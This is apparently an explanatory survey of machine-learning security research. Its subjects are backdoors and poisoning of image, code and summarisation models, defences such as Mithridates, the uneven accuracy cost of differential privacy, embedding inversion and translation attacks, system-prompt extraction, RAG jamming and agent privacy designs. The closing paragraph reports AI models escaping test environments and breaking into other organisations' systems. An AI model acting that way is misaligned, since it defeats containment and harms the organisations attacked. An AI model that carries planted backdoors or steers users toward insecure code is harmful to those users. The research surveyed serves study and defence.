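On ImageNet, the model was 65.3% accurate on ordinary photos with or without the backdoor, but the backdoored version labelled 99% of photos containing a nine-pixel pattern as a hen. A backdoor can also make a model perform a different task. When the attacker changed one pixel in a photo, a model built to count faces identified four chosen people with 62% accuracy.

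Schuster and Shmatikov studied attackers who can edit public text or code that others will train on. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) attacked word embeddings, which place words with similar meanings close together. The embeddings they studied depend on how often words appear near one another, so an attacker can calculate which added sentences will move a word. By poisoning the training text, the team made a résumé search engine rank a chosen résumé first for terms such as "iOS". Any other system that used the same embeddings could inherit the altered meanings.

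Later that year, in *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) targeted tools that suggest code to programmers. They tried to make the tool recommend ECB, an insecure encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. After they trained a model based on GPT-2 on specially written files, the probability that ECB was its top suggestion for an encryption mode rose from 0% to 100%.

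They could also target one project by teaching the model to recognise something distinctive near the top of that project's files, such as an author's name. ECB then became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never elsewhere. The attacker retrained the model directly to get these figures. An attacker without that access could plant the same files in public code repositories and wait for the tool's developer to collect them. GPT-2 is tiny compared with today's models, so the percentages do not carry over to current coding tools.

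Bias in a summary is harder to prove than a wrong label or insecure code, because an article has many acceptable summaries. In *Spinning Language Models* (2021), Bagdasarian and Shmatikov exploited this by training a summariser to write positive summaries whenever an article contained a chosen word. They had no positive summaries to train on, so they connected the summariser to a second model that rates sentiment and used its ratings to push the summariser towards more favourable words.

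The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% on BBC articles containing the trigger word. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change. The effect varied considerably with the material, and the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points on a larger collection from 38 publishers.

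In later work without Shmatikov, Bagdasarian has applied the idea to image generators and has also worked on robot learning. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), written with Houmansadr and others, describes a generator that draws what the user asked for but adds the attacker's bias to details the user left open.

### Making backdoors harder to plant

By 2023 researchers had proposed dozens of defences, many of which required companies to overhaul how they trained models. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov (2023) doubted that ordinary engineers would do this, especially since nobody had publicly reported a backdoor attack on a model in commercial use. They proposed that engineers defend models using a step they already perform, the search for good training settings, such as how fast the model learns and how much noise to add to the labels.

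The engineer first measures how much data an attacker would have to poison. Since nobody knows which backdoor an attacker will choose, the engineer plants a very easy one, a pattern covering 5% of each image, and increases the share of poisoned images until the backdoor starts to work. Realistic backdoors are harder to learn, so they need more poisoned data. The engineer then searches for settings that keep the model accurate but make it slow to learn the easy backdoor. (The name comes from a king who supposedly took small doses of poison to build up immunity.)

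With ordinary settings, a CIFAR-10 model learned the easy backdoor from three of its 50,000 training images. With the new settings, it needed about 16, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. For more realistic backdoors, the attacker needed about three times as much poisoned data as with ordinary settings. In federated learning, where the attacker could poison data but not rewrite updates, the share of participants the attacker needed rose from 4% to 9%.

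Stronger protection quickly reduces accuracy. Making the attacker poison about ten times as much data lowered accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42. Even moderate settings can harm particular groups. When Bagdasarian and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photos from the training data, the protected model became worse at recognising cats, because a model protected in this way tends to ignore small numbers of images, whether they are suspicious or legitimate.

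### The uneven cost of differential privacy

Bagdasarian and Shmatikov had met the same problem four years earlier in the standard way of training a neural network with differential privacy. The method caps the influence of each training example and then adds random noise. Bagdasarian and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. (Omid Poursaeed is a third author of the conference version.)

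| Digit | Accuracy without differential privacy | Accuracy with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (well represented) | 99% | 98% |
| 8 (under-represented) | 97% | 77% |

The cap explains part of the gap. A model makes larger errors on examples it has rarely seen, and larger errors produce larger corrections. Early in training, corrections for the rare 8s had an average size of about 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. A cap of 1 cuts a correction of 12 to a twelfth of its size but a correction of 3 only to a third, so the model learns the rare digit more slowly. The cap alone reduced accuracy on 8s from 97% to 93%, and most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the cap with noise.

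The pattern held for data about people as well as for digits. When a gender classifier was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, differential privacy reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Differential privacy also reduced the accuracy of sentiment analysis more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in Standard American English. In several tests, accuracy fell most for the groups on which the ordinary model was already least accurate. Other researchers soon looked for remedies, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020).

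A company that caps updates as a simple defence against federated backdoors should check accuracy for each group of users, because the overall average can hide a large loss for a small group.

At Apple, Bagdasarian and Song worked on making private training more useful, and with colleagues they wrote *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022). A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a language model reads. Developers normally build one by counting words, which is a problem when the words come from private messages. Using public text instead made the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, 20% worse. The team had the partly trained model generate text and built the tokenizer from that, which brought perplexity within 1% of the result from a tokenizer built on users' own words. Differential privacy already limited what the model could reveal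 about users, and the text it generated revealed nothing beyond that limit.

Song continued to work on putting federated learning into practice. *pfl-research* (2024), by Song and colleagues at Apple, introduced free software for simulating private federated learning. In their tests, it ran 7 to 72 times faster than other open-source tools. *Private Federated Learning in Real World Application* (2025), by Song and others, described using the method on people's own devices to train a model that selects apps.

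## How did this work carry over to language models and agents?

Services that answer questions about a company's documents often store an embedding of each passage and find the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An outside provider may host these embeddings. Because an embedding is only a list of several hundred numbers, sharing it can seem safer than sharing the text.

### Turning embeddings back into text

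Song and Raghunathan tested this assumption at Google Brain, without Shmatikov, in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020). They studied embedding inversion, or recovering a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. Their attacks recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence, but not the word order. Embeddings also helped reveal who wrote a text. With only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a classifier told hundreds of authors apart 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods.

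Shmatikov, Morris and two colleagues tried to recover the exact wording of a text from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced their method, Vec2Text. The attacker must be able to query the encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings.

1. A model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings guesses the text behind the target embedding.
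2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target.
3. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected version.
4. The attacker repeats the correction up to 50 times, keeping the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Vec2Text's first guess was almost never exactly right, but after 50 rounds it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word (a token is a word or part of one). On embeddings from a commercial OpenAI model, it recovered 61% of passages of about that length but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from hospital notes, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' real names with invented ones. Preparing the attack was cheap, since OpenAI charged about $35 at 2023 prices to embed five million passages.

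Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need "the same precautions as raw data", but they also found a simple defence against Vec2Text. Adding a little random noise to every embedding made search results only 2% worse but cut the attack's score for matching the original wording to 13% of its previous level. Storing the numbers in each embedding less precisely also weakens the attack.

Collin Zhang then developed an attack that handles noise better and does not need a new model for each encoder. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), an ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, one token at a time. The attacker embeds each version and keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding. Once this produces a rough match, the attacker asks the language model for similar sentences and searches again. An optional correction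 model, which takes ten minutes to train and works with any encoder, brings the wording closer to the original.

The team tried this method, ZSinvert, on the opening lines of internal emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. Reconstructing each email took about 30 seconds. The team used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the original, which is a low bar, and more than 80% did with every encoder tested. The wording was often garbled, but a note congratulating someone on a promotion was still recognisable as one. ZSinvert also kept working at the noise level that had severely degraded Vec2Text's results.

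Zhang and colleagues argued that giving a third party the embeddings of confidential documents "is equivalent to sharing the documents themselves". This is a sound rule for deciding whom to trust with embeddings, but the literal claim is too strong for long passages, whose exact wording Vec2Text seldom recovered.

### Translating between unknown encoders

Vec2Text and ZSinvert both require queries to the encoder that produced the embeddings, but someone who steals a database of embeddings may not know which encoder that was. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement with vec2vec, which translates the stolen embeddings into those of an encoder the attacker has.

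Two encoders can give the same sentence different numbers, but if both capture meaning, the distances between sentences should form a similar pattern, as on two maps of a city drawn at different angles. Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that large enough models converge on the same underlying representation. Jha and colleagues, including Morris and Shmatikov, proposed a stronger version for text, that a program can learn to translate one encoder's embeddings into the other's without seeing any text embedded by both.

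The attacker starts with the stolen embeddings and a separate collection made by embedding other texts with a known encoder. The attacker does not need the original documents, only a general idea of what they are, such as English text. A neural network then learns the translation

F(u) = B(T(A(u)))

where u is a stolen embedding. A converts it to a shared space, T is a network that processes embeddings from both encoders, and B converts the result to the known encoder's space. Similar components translate in the opposite direction, giving a reverse translation G.

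Nobody can show the network a correct translation, so training relies on four constraints:

- **Resemblance:** translated embeddings should look like real ones. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and the translator adjusts until it no longer can. The same test applies in the shared space.
- **Reconstruction:** an embedding that goes into the shared space and straight back should be almost unchanged.
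- **Round trips:** an embedding translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return to nearly the same place. Training therefore reduces ‖G(F(u)) − u‖², the squared distance between the start and the end of the trip.
- **Relative positions:** texts that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

The researchers tested each translated embedding by checking whether the closest of thousands of real embeddings came from the same text. For one pair of encoders, it did 91% of the time. That figure fell to zero when they removed either the round-trip or the relative-position constraint.

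The table gives the range of results for encoders built on different underlying models. Encoders that shared an underlying model were often similar enough to match without translation.

| Test | Candidates | Correct match was closest |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based passages | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia-based passages, to or from CLIP, which also handles images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

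Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, reached 0.92 in the main results (the introduction gives 0.96). The team used ZSinvert to extract some information from translated embeddings of up to 80% of 50 sampled Enron emails, for the most favourable pairs of encoders. They also tried to identify patients' conditions from medical records by choosing ten of 2,673 disease descriptions for each record. At least one choice was right for 9–36% of records when the encoders were built on different models.

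Even the medical test was easier for the attacker than a real theft would be. The translator was trained on a million Wikipedia-based passages embedded by the supposedly unknown encoder, whereas someone who stole a hospital's database would have only the hospital's embeddings. The attacker would also need many of them. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, one translator found the correct match 81% of the time, but with 10,000 it did so only 1% of the time.

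Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 attempts succeeded for a pair of unrelated encoders, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. A full run usually took one to seven days. Jha and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. By then *mini-vec2vec* (2025) had proposed a simpler version that uses linear transformations instead of deep networks.

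Other researchers have been reducing what an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a 2026 method by Kim and colleagues that needs no advance training or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, though the attacker must still be able to query the encoder. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) targets embeddings protected by noise, training a network to remove the noise before the attack begins. Vec2Text remains in use, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends it to newer commercial encoders.

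### Recovering hidden prompts

Companies that build products on language models often write long hidden instructions, called system prompts, and may regard them as trade secrets. The instructions affect everything the model writes, so its output contains clues to their content.

A language model chooses each token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Shmatikov and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. It recovered exactly 27% of the prompts given to a version of Meta's Llama 2 word for word. Hiding the probabilities gives a service only limited protection, because an attacker can often reconstruct them with enough queries.

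Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov then showed how to recover prompts without the probabilities. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), the attacker collects several ordinary answers to the same unknown prompt, and a trained model infers the prompt from what they have in common. A filter that blocks suspicious questions would not help, because the attacker does not need to trick the system into repeating its instructions. The trained model also worked on answers from language models it had not been trained on.

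Both results are now old. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir and Finlayson worked with Morris on a method that uses the probabilities from several successive tokens. It recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many exact prompts as earlier methods, raising the share from 17% to 60% in one test. *PTP* (2026) instead trains a model to generate text in reverse, from the answer back to the prompt. It is safest to assume that a determined user can recover at least the gist of a system prompt, and to keep passwords and customer data out of it.

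### Misleading images and documents

Some encoders map images, sounds and text to points in one space, called embeddings, so that a photo of a dog lands near the word "dog". In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Tingwei Zhang, Jha, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov made small changes to an image or sound to move its embedding close to that of text the attacker chose. A person still sees the original picture, but any system that relies on the embedding treats it as something else. The attacker does not need to know whether that system classifies images, describes them or generates new ones. A version of the attack also worked against Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose inner workings the team could not see.

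Schuster and Shmatikov had earlier poisoned the data that models learn from. With Avital Shafran, they turned to the documents that a trained model looks up when it answers a question. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that one added document could stop such a system from answering a chosen question. The system retrieves the document and then replies that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. An attacker could use this to hide a bad review or an inconvenient court record. The attack does not depend on prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Defences that look only for hidden instructions could therefore miss it.

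In 2025 Harold Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed that malicious content can also hijack a group of cooperating AI agents and make them run harmful code, even when the individual agents would refuse to.

### Deciding what an agent may share

An AI assistant that books medical appointments has to give the clinic some information about its user, so it would be useless if it kept everything secret. Shokri and Bagdasarian separately turned to contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who is now at Cornell Tech. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and the terms under which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist in confidence, but sending them to the patient's employer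 breaks the norms of medicine.

Shokri helped to test whether language models understand such norms. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, starts with questions about how sensitive various kinds of information are, then moves on to harder tasks, such as summarising a meeting without revealing a secret to someone who should not know it. In situations where people would not reveal private information, GPT-4 did so 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Those models are long out of date, but the test identified a problem that membership inference does not address. A model can leak a secret from the conversation without having memorised any training data.

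Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google proposed a remedy in *AirGapAgent* (2024). One colleague, Peter Kairouz, had earlier tested defences against Bagdasarian's federated backdoors. The team was concerned about outsiders who lie about the situation, such as a restaurant's booking agent that invents a medical emergency to obtain a customer's health records.

Their design divides the work between two models. The first has access to all the user's data and the original task, selects the data the task requires, and never receives messages from the outsider. The second exchanges messages with the outsider but has only the selected data, so a misleading message cannot make it reveal the rest. In their tests, an ordinary agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of user data, but a single misleading message reduced that to 45%. The divided agent protected 97%. However, the protection depends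 on how well the first model selects the data, and a task that changes halfway through may require data that was held back.

Bagdasarian has since applied the same reasoning to agents' actions. For example, deleting emails is fine if the user asked the agent to clear out junk mail, but alarming if the user asked for a summary. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Lillian Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed generating a new security policy for each task, because general-purpose assistants do too many different things for anyone to write all the rules in advance. The policy would restrict the agent's actions and be in a form that a person can check.

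Bagdasarian and Shokri worked together on *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), led by Sahar Abdelnabi. It deals with agents that negotiate with one another over many messages, for instance to plan a trip. One safeguard converts incoming messages into a restricted language that the developer controls, which leaves little room for hidden instructions or manipulation. Another reduces personal data to the level of detail the task needs, so a travel agent might learn which dates the user is free but not what the user is doing on the other dates. The system derives its rules from earlier conversations, which lets it adapt to new tasks, but those rules may not cover an unfamiliar kind of request.

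Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu criticised this whole area of research in a 2025 position paper, arguing that many papers on language models adopt the vocabulary of contextual integrity without its fundamental principles, a practice they called "CI-washing". The criticism is reasonable for tests that compare a model's answers with survey responses, because Nissenbaum's theory also requires judging whether a norm is legitimate, and a survey can only show that it is common. It applies less to AirGapAgent, because keeping unneeded data from the model that talks to outsiders is useful whichever norms one adopts.

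Containing agents had become much more urgent by late 2026, after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) called for better alignment and stronger containment, and recommended that developers initially keep hacking-capable models offline. It also proposed an international body to set standards and record containment failures, which organisations would have to report and eventually make public. The letter's 420 signatories include Bagdasarian and De Cristofaro.
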